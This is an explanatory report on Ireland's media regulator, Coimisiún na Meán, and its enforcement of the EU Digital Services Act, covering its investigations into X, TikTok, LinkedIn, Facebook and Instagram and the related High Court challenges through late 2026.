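# Coimisiún na Meán's investigations and enforcement under the EU Digital Services Act

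## What is Coimisiún na Meán, and what can it do to a platform under the DSA?

Coimisiún na Meán (Irish for "the Media Commission") is Ireland's regulator for broadcasting, video on demand and online platforms. It began work in March 2023 under the Online Safety and Media Regulation Act 2022. The same Act dissolved the regulator's predecessor, the Broadcasting Authority of Ireland, according to *Irish Online Safety and Media Regulation Act 2022 signed into law* (2022), a notice from SCL, a society for technology lawyers.

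The regulator is also Ireland's Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that every member state must name as responsible for the Digital Services Act (DSA). The DSA is a 2022 EU regulation that sets the duties of online platforms towards their users and the public. Ireland named Coimisiún na Meán in a statute that took effect on 17 February 2024. The Law Reform Commission's *Digital Services Act 2024* (2024) gives the consolidated text of that statute.

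The DSA is separate from Ireland's Online Safety Code, a set of national rules for video-sharing platforms that carries its own fines of up to €20 million or 10% of relevant turnover, whichever is greater. The regulator opened an investigation under the Code into age checks and parental controls on X on 8 September 2026, which Molloy announced in *Investigation commenced into X under Online Safety Code* (2026).

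### Why a Dublin regulator matters across the EU

Under Article 56 of the DSA, the member state where a provider has its main establishment holds "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce" the regulation, with exceptions for the largest platforms. The provider is the person or company legally responsible for the platform (who that is has been disputed in court). Its main establishment is the head office or registered office from which it runs its finances and operations. Where the user lives makes no difference, so if a platform's reporting form fails someone in Warsaw and the provider's main establishment is in Dublin, the national authority with power over the provider is the Irish one.

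Many platforms have their European base in Ireland. In September 2024, the regulator wrote to providers about their reporting tools. Bolton's *Media regulator opens review of TikTok, Meta and X* lists the recipients as TikTok, X, YouTube, Meta, LinkedIn, Temu, Pinterest, Shein, Etsy, Dropbox, Hostelworld and Tumblr.

The regulator shares responsibility for the biggest of these with the European Commission ("the Commission"). A very large online platform is one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the Commission has designated for extra duties. Only the Commission can enforce those duties, which are set out in Section 5 of Chapter III of the DSA. They include assessing and reducing the risks that the service poses to society, paying for independent audits, keeping a public archive of advertisements and giving researchers access to data. If a user complains to the regulator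 that a platform has underestimated its effect on teenagers' mental health, the regulator can only pass the complaint to the Commission.

Both authorities can enforce the rest of the DSA against a very large platform, but the Commission has priority. Once it has opened proceedings, Irish law forbids the regulator to start investigating "the same infringement". If the regulator is already investigating, Article 66 of the DSA removes its power to continue. A commentary on *Article 66* explains this as protection against double jeopardy, so that a provider faces only one set of proceedings for the same conduct. The regulator's officers can still use their powers to search and demand documents on the Commission's behalf. In September 2026, Molloy counted four Commission investigations in which the regulator was involved.

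The Irish statute does not define the word "same". The two authorities can clearly pursue one platform at the same time over different duties, but it is less clear what happens when two cases concern the same duty but different features of the service.

Coimisiún na Meán can also refer cases to the European Commission. Under Article 65 of the DSA, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, a national coordinator can ask the Commission to look into a very large platform that it suspects of breaching the Section 5 duties, or of systemic breaches of any other duties that seriously affect users in its country. In Ireland, the Competition and Consumer Protection Commission, rather than either of these authorities, enforces Articles 30 to 32, which deal with traders on online marketplaces.

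### The duties that matter most here

The regulator's DSA investigations turn on four provisions, all of them duties that it shares with the Commission.

Article 16 requires a notice and action mechanism, which lets anyone report content they think is illegal and must be easy to access and use. Reports normally include the sender's name and email address, but under Article 16(2)(c) people must be able to report suspected child sexual abuse material anonymously. The provider must decide on each report carefully and not arbitrarily, and tell the sender the outcome and how to challenge it. In the recitals of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), "illegal" covers anything that breaks EU law or a member state's law, from terrorist content to counterfeit goods. It does not cover content that only breaks the platform's own rules.

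Article 20 requires platforms to let users appeal decisions through an internal complaint-handling system. Users have at least six months after a decision to appeal free of charge, whether the platform removed their post, suspended their account or refused to act on their report. Unlike Article 16, Article 20 also covers decisions made under the platform's own terms. Qualified staff must supervise the outcome, so a platform cannot leave appeals entirely to software.

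Article 25 bans dark patterns, which are interface designs that deceive or manipulate users or seriously impair their ability to make a free and informed choice. When it announced two of its investigations, Coimisiún na Meán (2025) linked this ban to Article 16 with the example of a reporting menu that leads people to believe they are reporting illegal content when they are only flagging a breach of the platform's terms.

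Article 27(3) concerns recommender systems, the software that selects and ranks what a user sees in a feed. If a platform offers more than one way of ranking, such as a personalised feed and a chronological one, users must be able to choose between them and switch at any time. The control must be directly and easily accessible from the feed itself, not buried several menus deep. Article 27(3) does not require platforms to offer a second feed, but Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling the user. Only the European Commission can enforce Article 38, so Coimisiún na Meán can act if a platform hides the control, but not if a very large platform fails to offer an option without profiling.

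### From a refused report to the regulator

Suppose a woman in Cork reports a post that she believes is illegal incitement to hatred. The platform replies that the post will stay up. She appeals, and a minute later the platform sends an automated rejection without giving reasons.

Article 53 of the DSA gives users the right to complain about a platform to the Digital Services Coordinator of the country where they live. For users in Ireland, that is Coimisiún na Meán. A user in Lyon with a complaint about a platform based in Ireland would go to the French coordinator, which can forward the complaint to Coimisiún na Meán with an opinion attached.

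A user's complaint to Coimisiún na Meán has to allege that the provider failed to comply with the DSA. A decision about her post that she simply thinks is wrong will not usually amount to a breach, but an appeal system that no human supervises might well. If she wants a second opinion on the post itself, she can go to a certified out-of-court dispute body under Article 21, although its decisions do not bind the platform.

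A complainant first goes to the Contact Centre, which gives advice and, as Coimisiún na Meán (2025) explained when it opened its investigation into X, can escalate a problem to the Complaints Team. According to Coimisiún na Meán's *Digital Services Act complaints process*, staff then check that the complainant is in the EU, that the provider is established in Ireland and that the complaint concerns a possible infringement. Next, they work out whether they, the Commission, the consumer authority or another country's coordinator should handle it. If they keep the complaint, they usually question the complainant or the provider before proposing what to do.

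At that point the regulator can serve a compliance notice, open an investigation, dismiss the complaint as trivial, frivolous, vexatious or made in bad faith, or take any other step it thinks fit. It has to tell both sides what it proposes, and it invites the provider to respond but does not specifically invite the complainant. This is in slight tension with Article 53, which gives both parties a right to be heard.

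Her complaint may go to Platform Supervision, the team that monitors how providers comply. It may be most useful there, because many similar complaints can point to a faulty system, even though a single bad appeal proves little. In September 2024, as Bolton reported, one in three of the regulator's digital services complaints concerned trouble reporting illegal content, and the regulator began a supervisory review of the twelve providers listed above.

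The supervision team's usual tool is the information request, a set of written questions about how a system works. Answering the September 2024 requests was voluntary, according to *Coimisiún na Meán launches review of reporting mechanisms for illegal content*, a note by the law firm William Fry. Article 51 of the DSA requires coordinators to have the power to demand information, but Ireland's Act attaches that power to formal investigations.

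If the answers do not satisfy the regulator, it can serve a compliance notice. The notice sets out the infringement, the grounds, and what the provider must do or stop doing by a set date. The provider has 14 days to appeal to the District Court. Ignoring the notice is a criminal offence, punishable by up to six months in prison or a class B fine of at most €4,000. For a large platform, a conviction might matter more than such a small fine.

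Compliance notices are available for some DSA provisions, including Article 16(1) and Article 25, but not for Article 20 or Article 27. So the regulator could not use one to fix the appeal system in the Cork example, and would have to persuade the provider or investigate.

### The formal investigation

The Broadcasting Act 2009 does not require Coimisiún na Meán to issue a compliance notice before opening a formal investigation, although Bolton and the European Audiovisual Observatory both presented the notice as the step below one. Under Part 8B of the Act, in the Law Reform Commission's *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009) as updated to June 2025, an investigation needs only a "reason to suspect" an infringement.

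A commissioner or staff member with the necessary authority directs an authorised officer to investigate and sets the terms in writing. The regulator notifies the European Commission and all other Digital Services Coordinators. The provider receives details of the suspicion and the material behind it, and has 10 working days to respond. The officer can extend this deadline by up to 10 more.

Cooperation is compulsory from this stage. The officer can enter and search business premises, copy or remove documents, and require the provider's current and former staff to produce material or attend for questioning. If there is prima facie evidence of a continuing infringement and a risk of serious harm before the case ends, the regulator can order interim measures immediately, without going to court.

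The officer then writes a draft report, gives the provider 28 days to comment, and finalises it. The report cannot recommend a fine or an amount. The provider gets another 28 days to make submissions on the final report. A panel of commissioners then decides on the balance of probabilities whether the provider broke the law and, if so, whether to fine it. The panel must have an odd number of members, at least three, and excludes any commissioner who ordered the investigation. It sets the amount of any fine only after a further round of submissions.

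| Conduct | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- |
| Infringing the DSA, breaking a commitment agreement or ignoring an order for interim measures | 6% of turnover in the preceding financial year |
| Obstructing an inspection, failing to supply information, or supplying false or misleading information | 1% of income or turnover in the preceding financial year |
| Continuing to defy an authorised officer's demand | 5% of average daily income or turnover, for each day |
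| Continuing to defy a notice to end an infringement | 5% of average daily turnover, for each day |

These caps implement Article 52 of the DSA, which bases them on worldwide turnover. The Irish text refers only to the turnover of the "inquiry subject", the company under investigation, so the size of the cap can depend a good deal on which company that is.

Neither these penalties nor the finding of infringement takes effect until a court confirms it. The provider has 28 days to appeal, to the High Court if the fine exceeds €75,000 and otherwise to the Circuit Court. The court can replace the decision with its own or send it back, but an error of law or fact justifies this only if it is "serious and significant", or if several smaller errors together amount to one. If the provider does not appeal, the regulator must ask the Circuit Court to confirm the decision. The court must do so unless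 it finds a manifest and fundamental error of law or a manifestly disproportionate fine. The money goes to the Irish exchequer, so a complainant who wants compensation has to sue for it.

A provider has at least about 16 weeks in total to respond and appeal. Part 8B sets no deadline for an ordinary investigation or for the court. The process delays both the fine and any notice to end the infringement, because the regulator can issue that notice only after a court has upheld the finding. If the provider still refuses to comply, the regulator can eventually ask the High Court to block access to the service in Ireland for up to 28 days at a time, but only if the infringement involves a crime that threatens someone's life or safety.

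A commitment agreement avoids most of this. It is a binding written contract in which the provider promises measures to fix a compliance problem and the regulator can promise, in return, not to take specified steps. Coimisiún na Meán says the two sides can enter into these agreements during an investigation, though the Law Reform Commission's text allows them "at any time". They don't require an admission of wrongdoing or a court's approval. The regulator can end an agreement if the provider breaks it or obtained it with incomplete or misleading information, and a breach exposes the provider to the full 6% fine.

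## What has it investigated, and what does it suspect?

### The September 2024 review

On 12 September 2024 the regulator wrote to the twelve providers listed above, mainly to find out whether people could easily report illegal content. It was responding to the user complaints mentioned above, its own initial review, and complaints passed on by other European regulators, according to SCL's *Coimisiún na Meán reviews online platforms’ compliance with Digital Services Act* (2024). One in three complaints concerned reports of illegal content, but this can't show how often reporting fails, because people whose reports go through have little reason to contact a regulator.

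The letters asked about providers' duties to have a notice and action mechanism (Article 16) and a single point of contact where users can reach them quickly (Article 12). Article 12 does not say how or when the provider must reply, as the law firm A&L Goodbody noted in *Coimisiún na Meán announces suite of information requests to investigate DSA compliance* (2024). Eight of the twelve recipients ran very large online platforms. The other four (Dropbox, Etsy, Hostelworld and Tumblr) were smaller, so the Commission had no role in supervising them.

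The regulator asked all twelve about Article 12, but it did not ask Meta or Shein about Article 16 because the Commission was already examining them on that point. The Commission was also investigating X, but the regulator said its Article 16 questions to X did not overlap with that case (Mc Gowran, 2024, *TikTok, Meta and X face Irish DSA probe*). This division of work probably explains why the regulator's later investigations into reporting tools did not include Facebook or Instagram.

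The regulator had sent DSA information requests before September 2024, including one to Meta after online threats against Simon Harris, then Ireland's prime minister. A&L Goodbody described that month's round as the first that appeared to be coordinated across the industry. Providers could decline to answer, but under the Online Safety Code the regulator can compel answers without opening an investigation. It used that power in June 2025 to order X to explain how it protected children, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *CnaM wants compliance details from X* (2025).

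Coimisiún na Meán reported the results of its review on 2 December 2025, almost fifteen months after the review began. It announced investigations into TikTok and LinkedIn and said that some other providers had made "significant changes" to their reporting tools after talking to its staff. It had also asked several providers for more information, this time about dark patterns as well as Article 16. It did not name the providers that had made changes or describe the changes, and it was still assessing whether they worked, so it is hard for an outsider to judge how much the review improved.

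### Five investigations

The regulator opened five formal investigations under the DSA between November 2025 and May 2026. As of 17 November 2026, it does not appear to have announced a finding in any of them.

| Opened | Platform | Articles | Latest reported stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 November 2025 | X | 20(1), 20(3) | Elon Musk asking the High Court to halt it (June 2026) |
| 2 December 2025 | TikTok | 16(1), 16(2)(c), 25 | Under way (May 2026) |
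| 2 December 2025 | LinkedIn | 16(1), 16(2)(c), 25 | Under way (May 2026) |
| 5 May 2026 | Facebook | 27(3), 25(1) | Meta Platforms asking the High Court to halt it (July 2026) |
| 5 May 2026 | Instagram | 27(3), 25(1) | Meta Platforms asking the High Court to halt it (July 2026) |

### X and the right to appeal

The regulator's first DSA investigation has a narrower subject than much of the public criticism of X. Politicians and campaigners had complained about scam advertisements and hateful posts that X left online. The investigation is about what a user can do after X has decided to leave a post up. In its announcement, Coimisiún na Meán set out three questions:

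- If someone reports a post for breaking X's terms of service and X decides not to remove it, can that person appeal?
- Does X properly tell people what happened to their report, and that they have a right to appeal?
- Is X's internal complaint-handling system easy to access and use?

Digital Services Commissioner John Evans, who leads the regulator's DSA enforcement, said there was reason to suspect that X was breaching Article 20, "in particular Article 20(1) and Article 20(3)". Article 20(1) contains the right to appeal, and Article 20(3) requires the appeal system to be easy to access and user-friendly. The third question concerns this second requirement.

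Suppose a user reports a post that ridicules a classmate's disability, because she thinks it breaks X's rules on abuse, and X replies that the post will stay up. If the regulator's suspicion is right, she may have no way to ask X to reconsider, although the post's author could have appealed if X had removed it. A platform that hears appeals only from authors can correct wrongful removals, but not wrongful decisions to leave posts up. And if X never tells the user what it decided, she may not know there is a decision to appeal.

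The user's other options are weak. If the post is cruel but not illegal, the duties in Article 16 don't help her. An out-of-court dispute body's decision would not bind X. Suing in a local court may also fail, even over posts that might be illegal. In July 2025 a Berlin court dismissed a case against X over antisemitic posts, finding that it lacked jurisdiction because the place of performance was Ireland, according to heise online's *Irish media regulator investigates X for DSA violations in content moderation*.

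The case began with concerns within the regulator's own Platform Supervision Team. A user complaint and information from HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online hate, added to those concerns. heise online gave the user and HateAid a larger role than the regulator did, reporting that the investigation followed their complaints.

The regulator did not say what HateAid had sent it. However, HateAid had been testing how platforms handle reports and appeals, and it published the results in *Recht ohne Reichweite* ("Law Without Reach", 2025) the month after the investigation opened. Between April 2024 and July 2025, HateAid reported 301 posts on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X, all of which its lawyers, working in pairs, had judged very likely illegal. It also filed 134 internal appeals and took 50 cases to out-of-court dispute bodies.

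X removed about 74% of the posts that HateAid reported, the highest share of the five platforms. TikTok removed less than half and YouTube about a third. HateAid's main criticism of X was that it appeared to use software to make decisions but did not disclose this, although Article 16(6) requires it to. X often answered within minutes, with very formulaic replies. Across the five platforms, HateAid also found that some reports never received a decision, that replies were hard to match to reports, and that users got poor guidance on how to challenge an outcome.

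These results give some support to the concerns behind the regulator's second and third questions. They are less relevant to the first, which concerns posts that users think break X's own terms, because HateAid tested illegal posts. HateAid also chose the posts itself and presented its results as qualitative patterns, so the percentages may not hold for reports in general. Even with the high removal rate, X could still be in breach of Article 20 if users cannot appeal its decisions on the remaining quarter of reported posts.

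X's potential fine is hard to estimate because the company is private and does not publish its accounts. The Irish Examiner's *Elon Musk’s X faces Irish investigation that could lead to multimillion-euro fines* cited the $4.51 billion in advertising revenue that Twitter, as X was then called, reported for 2021. Six per cent of that would be about $270 million, but X's current turnover could be very different. The fine also depends on whose turnover counts. According to The Currency's *A full frontal attack on regulators ability to investigate social media giants*, the regulator notified X, its owner Elon Musk and the US company X Holdings Corp of the investigation.

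X does not seem to have responded publicly when the investigation opened. The Irish Examiner and Ireland's public broadcaster, RTÉ (*Coimisiún na Meán opens investigation into X*), both asked it for comment, and neither reported a reply. By 9 June 2026, Musk was trying to halt the investigation in the High Court, according to The Irish Times' *Irish media regulator believes Elon Musk has ‘decisive influence’ over X* (2026). In July, X argued there that the regulator had acted unlawfully in referring information to its supervisory team, according to The Irish Times' *X accuses Coimisiún na Meán of ‘kicking the can down the road’* (2026).

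### TikTok, LinkedIn and the reporting menu

The TikTok and LinkedIn investigations concern an earlier step, when a user first tries to report a post. Both grew out of the September 2024 review. In both, the regulator is asking whether the tool for reporting illegal content is easy to access and use, whether people can report suspected child sexual abuse material anonymously, and whether the tool's design deceives people into not reporting content as illegal.

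The suspected deception matters because only a report of illegal content triggers the provider's duties under Article 16. The option to report illegal content may appear next to one for reporting a breach of the platform's own rules. A user who picks "hate speech" from a list might reasonably believe she has reported a crime when the platform has only recorded a possible breach of its terms.

Coimisiún na Meán described the problem in two slightly different ways. It said that the tools were liable to confuse people into believing they had reported content as illegal when they had not, while Evans said that the design "may deter people from reporting content as illegal". Users who are deterred understand the choice but give up, perhaps because the form is long or its wording is off-putting. To show confusion, the regulator would need to know what users believed they were reporting, whereas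 it could look for deterrence in how many people start an illegal-content report and abandon it.

HateAid's study offers some outside support for the suspicion about TikTok. HateAid tested five platforms, including TikTok, and found that all of them had overly complex reporting routes that were not clearly separated, off-putting wording and misleading design. It did not test LinkedIn.

The question about anonymous reports is simpler, and the regulator can largely answer it by trying the forms. If a form for reporting suspected child sexual abuse material requires a name or email address, the provider probably does not comply. The regulator said it had reason to suspect that neither platform allowed anonymous reports of this kind, but it did not describe the forms or the tests behind that suspicion.

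The regulator's December 2025 announcement mentioned no compliance notice to TikTok or LinkedIn. Evans said the regulator could use its tools "up to and including investigations" where it had concerns about significant non-compliance.

LinkedIn disputed the suspicion in general terms, telling the Irish Examiner that it had "effective mechanisms for users to report content that may be illegal" and would continue to engage with regulators (*Media watchdog launches TikTok and LinkedIn investigations over illegal content reporting concerns*). TikTok said it was committed to meeting its DSA obligations, had received the notice of investigation that day and would review it in full. Neither company's statement addressed anonymous reporting.

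### Meta and the feed without profiling

On 5 May 2026 the regulator opened separate investigations into Meta's Facebook and Instagram over users' choice of feed. A feed based on profiling ranks posts according to what the system has learned about the user from what they like, interact with or spend time on. In *Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram* (2026), Coimisiún na Meán said it was concerned that dark patterns might prevent people from choosing a feed that does not use profiling.

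Coimisiún na Meán is examining under Article 27(3) whether users can select and change their preferred feed directly, easily and at any time. An app might fail that test if it returned to the personalised feed whenever the user reopened it. The regulator is also examining under Article 25(1) whether the design deceives or manipulates users into staying with the personalised feed. A setting could be easy to find and still breach Article 25(1), for example if the app showed a misleading warning to anyone who tried to switch.

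The regulator said the investigations followed reviews by its supervision team and "an assessment of complaints". It did not name the complainants, but four organisations recognised their own complaint among them. They were Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group; EDRi, a European network of such groups; GFF, a German organisation that brings civil rights cases; and Convocation Research + Design. They had complained together in April 2025, acting for an Irish user of both platforms. The four organisations described the complaint in EDRi's *Ireland investigates Meta for breaching the DSA* (2026).

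While the regulator was still assessing the complaint, Bits of Freedom sued Meta in the Netherlands over the same issue. Bits of Freedom won in 2025, and in March 2026 the Court of Appeal upheld the ruling, citing Meta's "continuing unlawful conduct" in violation of the DSA. According to EDRi, the court ordered Meta to remove deceptive design from both apps and to make a feed without profiling easy to find and choose. Meta made the changes only for users in the Netherlands, where the court has jurisdiction.

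The Dutch courts have ruled against Meta, but the Irish case is still a suspicion that the regulator has to decide on its own evidence. Even so, it is probably the best supported of the five suspicions, because two courts have already heard Meta's side and ruled against it on very similar questions. The changes in the Netherlands also make it harder for Meta to argue that a more accessible control is technically impractical. If the regulator reaches the same conclusion as the Dutch courts, its decision could lead to changes across the EU.

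The fines at stake may be much larger than in the X case. In *Ireland Moves Deeper into DSA Oversight with New Meta Dark Patterns Probe* (2026), Carolan estimated that Meta could be fined up to $12 billion for each violation. That estimate uses Meta's worldwide revenue, so it holds only if the cap is calculated from the whole group's turnover.

Meta's public response has mostly been about which company the regulator can investigate. By 13 July 2026, Meta Platforms, the US parent company, had asked the High Court to halt both inquiries, according to The Irish Times' *Facebook parent Meta launches legal challenge to Coimisiún na Meán investigations* (2026). Meta says only its subsidiary Meta Platforms Ireland Ltd provides the two platforms in the EU. That claim does not settle whether users can easily change their feed.

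### Since May 2026

The regulator does not appear to have opened another DSA investigation between May and mid-November 2026. Molloy still counted five DSA investigations when the regulator opened its case against X under the Online Safety Code on 8 September. The recent news listed beside Coimisiún na Meán's *Statement on the appointment of Sinéad McSweeney as Online Safety Commissioner* (2026), published on 17 November, includes new investigations into two radio stations, South East Radio and TippFM, but none into an online platform.

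In May 2026, Carolan said the four Commission cases involving the regulator were two into TikTok, one into X and one into Shein. The Commission and the regulator are therefore both investigating X and TikTok under the DSA, while the regulator has no DSA investigation of its own into Shein.

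## What did the companies argue in court, and what did the judges decide?

Ireland's High Court has been dealing with two disputes since late 2025. One is about who counts as a platform's provider, which determines whether the regulator can investigate a foreign parent company or Elon Musk. The other is about whether the regulator may pass information from user complaints to its supervision team. All the cases are judicial reviews, which test whether a public body acted lawfully, so no Irish judge has yet ruled on whether X, TikTok or Meta broke the DSA.

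By 7 December 2026 the regulator had won all three challenges on which a final High Court ruling had been reported, but Musk and X Holdings had delayed its first investigation by about eleven months.

### Who provides X?

The regulator addressed its November 2025 notice of investigation to the "provider of X in the European Union". It sent the notice to X's Irish company, X Internet Unlimited Company (XIUC), and to Musk and X Holdings Corp in the United States. On 2 December, lawyers for Musk and X Holdings replied that XIUC alone provided X to people in the EU, according to the Irish Legal News report *High Court*. They added that the notice was invalid because the regulator planned to start investigating their clients before deciding whether they were providers. Three days later, the regulator answered that the investigation was proper and would protect the clients' rights.

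On the same day, 5 December, the Commission published a decision in its own cases against X. It found that X Holdings owned all of XIUC through a chain of subsidiaries, and that Musk had decisive influence over X Holdings and therefore over XIUC. It concluded that the provider of X consisted of XIUC, X Holdings, X.AI Holdings Corp and Musk. Decisive influence is a concept from EU competition law, under which a parent company that controls how its subsidiary behaves can share liability for what the subsidiary does.

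The Commission's decision supports the regulator's approach, but the regulator must have reached its view independently, because it had sent its notice about three weeks earlier. The Irish Times reported that the regulator made the same point about Musk's "decisive influence" in court the following June.

On 8 December 2025 Ms Justice Mary Rose Gearty gave Musk and X Holdings permission to bring their challenge. Permission means only that a case is arguable. She also granted a stay, which suspended the investigation until the court could hear the case, according to The Irish Times' *Elon Musk and X granted High Court permission to challenge* (2025). XIUC brought a separate challenge, with Musk and X Holdings as notice parties (those affected by a case they did not bring), according to Echo Live's *Elon Musk and X granted High Court permission to challenge*.

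### The June 2026 hearing

Declan McGrath, the barrister for Musk and X Holdings, opened their case on 9 June 2026. Neilan (2026), in *Elon Musk and X open High Court action against Irish media watchdog*, reported his main arguments:

- Musk and X Holdings are based in the US and do not provide X in the EU. The regulator cannot extend its investigation beyond XIUC.
- An investigation that may lead to findings of a "criminal character" requires legal certainty, so the people it targets should know whether the law applies to them.
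- The regulator expanded the investigation to include Musk and X Holdings without giving them a way to appeal.

The third argument has some force. A provider can appeal only after the panel's decision, so Musk could face months of demands for documents before anyone decides whether he is a provider. Even if a court later found that he wasn't one, he would already have spent that time dealing with the demands.

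The difficulty for Musk's side is that the regulator may need to investigate to find out who controls a platform. Contracts, board minutes and internal instructions could show whether decisions about how X handles appeals are made in Dublin or Texas. The companies hold those records, and the regulator can force them to hand the records over only in a formal investigation. If it had to prove who the provider was before opening one, it would lack the most useful evidence.

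The regulator's power also depends on a main establishment in Ireland, and neither Musk nor X Holdings is based there. The regulator's position makes more sense if the provider is a single group with several members. XIUC in Dublin can then be the main establishment of the whole group, so the regulator does not need a separate Irish base for each member.

### The lead judgment and the December ruling

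In November 2026, Mr Justice Barry O'Donnell rejected the challenge by Musk and X Holdings and lifted the stay ([2026] IEHC 785). He intended the judgment as a "form of lead judgment" that would allow shorter rulings in other cases, according to The Irish Times' *High Court rejects Elon Musk’s ‘lead’ challenge to Coimisiún na Meán investigation* (18 November 2026).

O'Donnell also said that Musk and X Holdings could raise the same issues in new proceedings if the investigation goes against them, Irish Legal News reported. So they failed to get out of the investigation at the start, but they can still argue at the end that they do not provide X. This partly answers McGrath's complaint about the lack of an appeal. It also means that the regulator could investigate Musk for a year or more and then lose on this point.

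The second ruling, reported on 7 December, dealt more directly with the word "provider". The High Court refused a judicial review sought by an arm of X, in which Musk was a notice party, according to The Irish Times' *Elon Musk fails in second challenge against Irish media watchdog investigation protocols* (2026). This was probably XIUC's own challenge, since the parties match.

The regulator's side successfully argued that "provider" can cover more than one legal entity and cannot be "atomised" (O’Loughlin, 2026, *Elon Musk fails in second challenge against Irish media watchdog*). On this reading, the regulator can treat XIUC, its parent and its owner as parts of one provider.

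That does not make every parent company or large shareholder a provider. The regulator would presumably still need evidence tying each of them to the service. X Holdings' full ownership of XIUC is strong evidence of control. It would be much harder to show that a company was a provider if it owned 30% of a platform and had no say in how it ran.

### How the provider changes the fine

XIUC accepts that it provides X, but it still has reason to care who else counts as a provider, because a wider definition can bring in much more turnover and so raise the maximum fine.

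Suppose an Irish subsidiary has a turnover of €500 million and its group, including the subsidiary, has a turnover of €5 billion. These figures are invented.

| Maximum penalty | Irish subsidiary only | Whole group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Infringing the DSA (6% of annual turnover) | €30 million | €300 million |
| Supplying false information (1% of annual turnover) | €5 million | €50 million |
| Defying an officer's demand (5% of average daily turnover) | About €68,500 a day | About €685,000 a day |

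The difference depends on where the group records its revenue. If the Irish company recorded €4 billion of the group's €5 billion, its cap would be €240 million, and counting the whole group would add only €60 million. A broad definition would raise the cap much more for a group that records most of its revenue in the US.

Including Musk might not change the 6% cap, because the cap counts only turnover, and individuals usually have income and wealth but not turnover. It could make a difference if the regulator can also count the turnover of other companies he controls, but neither the November nor the December ruling is reported to have settled whether it can.

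### ByteDance and Meta make the same argument

TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, which is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, went to court over the investigation into TikTok's reporting tools. It argued that the regulator had no power to investigate it directly because the Irish company TikTok Technology Limited was the only provider.

Mr Justice Conleth Bradley (2026) gave judgment in *Bytedance Ltd -v- Coimisiún na Meán and Anor* on 26 March 2026 ([2026] IEHC 196). He refused to suspend the investigation and left the question of who provides TikTok for a full hearing, according to BP Intelligence's *Legal & Court Judgments* (2026), a digest of Irish court rulings. The digest is not very careful, since it gives the number of judgments that week as zero but lists eight. However, its account of the result is consistent with the regulator still treating the TikTok case as active in May.

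In its July 2026 challenge to the Facebook and Instagram investigations, Meta Platforms makes the same claim about its own Irish subsidiary. It is unclear whether the court has suspended the investigations while it considers the case.

The lead judgment hurts both companies' cases because High Court judges usually follow each other's rulings on the same point of law. O'Donnell wrote it with other cases in mind, though he may not have meant these two. Most likely, both investigations will continue with the parent companies included, and the parents will be able to contest their status if the regulator finds against them.

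That would change little for ByteDance, which had already failed in March to stop the TikTok investigation. The lead judgment mainly makes ByteDance's case harder to win at the full hearing. The effect on Meta Platforms could be greater if its investigations are suspended, because the regulator could cite the judgment when asking the court to let them restart.

Both companies can still try to show that their cases differ from X's. The Commission named Musk and X Holdings as part of X's provider after examining who owned and controlled the company. ByteDance and Meta Platforms could argue that their Irish subsidiaries make their own decisions about reporting tools or feeds. That argument would depend on evidence about how each group works, which is another reason for a court to wait until the regulator finishes investigating.

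In 2026 the Supreme Court also made it harder to get a stay. In a data protection case brought by TikTok ([2026] IESC 27), it held that a company must normally show a "strong case" that is likely to succeed before a judge will consider suspending a regulator's decision that affects the general public. The law firm Matheson's *Raising the bar* explained that serious harm to the company is not enough on its own. Musk and X Holdings got their stay before that ruling. A company seeking one now would have to meet the stricter test, and on the provider question the lead judgment would count against it.

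### Can the regulator pass complaints to its supervisors?

The second dispute began in October 2025, when the regulator decided to give its supervision team information from complaints about X's internal complaint system for possible future investigation. XIUC asked the High Court to quash that decision.

News reports often call this a challenge to an "investigation", which makes it easy to confuse with the Musk case. A referral only gives information to the supervision team. It is not a finding that X broke the law, and it can't lead to a fine unless the regulator later opens a formal investigation.

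X argued that the regulator was acting beyond its powers, according to The Irish Times' *Elon Musk’s ‘X’ loses High Court challenge handling of complaints* (2026). BP Intelligence gives section 201(4)(d) of the Broadcasting Act as the legal basis for the referral. That section probably lets the regulator take any other step it thinks fit. If so, the dispute was about how far this open-ended power extends.

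On 25 February 2026 X asked the court to suspend the October decision until the full hearing (The Irish Times, *Social-media company X challenges Coimisiún na Meán over handling of complaints*, 2026). It said it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm, face legal uncertainty and run up costs it could not recover. It also said the regulator might finish its work before the hearing, which would make X's case pointless (Irish Examiner, *Elon Musk’s X refused a stay by High Court*).

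On 4 March 2026, Mr Justice Cian Ferriter refused X's application in *X Internet Unlimited Company -v- Comisiún na Meán* ([2026] IEHC 127), a judgment covering two of X's cases. BP Intelligence reported that he considered which course carried the least risk of injustice and gave strong weight to the public interest in letting the DSA system operate. He also ordered that the full case move quickly. On 27 March he ordered X to pay the regulator's legal costs for the application, according to RTÉ's *Costs awarded against X after Coimisiún na Meán probe*.

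X's claim of irreparable harm looks weak at this stage. X might have to use some staff time and pay legal fees when supervisors read a set of complaints, but it would still have all the protections of Part 8B in any formal investigation that followed.

The full hearing took place in July. X accused the regulator of "kicking the can down the road" and of damaging the company's reputation, according to Waterford News' *Elon Musk's 'X' accuses media watchdog of damaging its reputation*. The grievance is understandable, because a platform stays under suspicion with no clear way to end it if the regulator neither upholds nor dismisses a complaint.

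X lost its High Court challenge on 8 October 2026. The judge ruled that the regulator can lawfully refer information from DSA complaints to its supervision team, and that the team can keep the complaints to identify possible compliance problems in future (O'Loughlin, 2026, *Elon Musk's X loses High Court challenge*).

The right to keep complaints may be the more useful part of the ruling, because a regulator that had to handle each complaint separately and then set it aside could miss patterns that point to a faulty system.

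### Five more cases from X

X filed another five judicial reviews on 21 and 22 July, less than three weeks after the July hearing and before it knew the result. The Irish Times' *X launches fresh court challenges against Coimisiún na Meán* (2026) said the new cases could involve decisions on complaints. The Irish Examiner's *Elon Musk's X brings another five judicial review actions* suggested that X may be trying to set a precedent by challenging several individual decisions.

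If X is objecting in these five cases to more referrals of the same kind, it will probably lose for the same reasons as in the October ruling. If it is objecting to how the regulator handled particular complaints, for example by ignoring evidence or not giving X a fair chance to respond, that ruling may not help the regulator much. The outcome of the cases was unclear as of early December 2026.

### Which investigations did the courts suspend?

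| Investigation | Suspended by a court? | Court challenge as of 7 December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X | Yes, from December 2025 to November 2026 | Musk and X Holdings lost; an arm of X lost separately |
| TikTok | No; the judge refused a stay in March 2026 | No final ruling reported on ByteDance's case |
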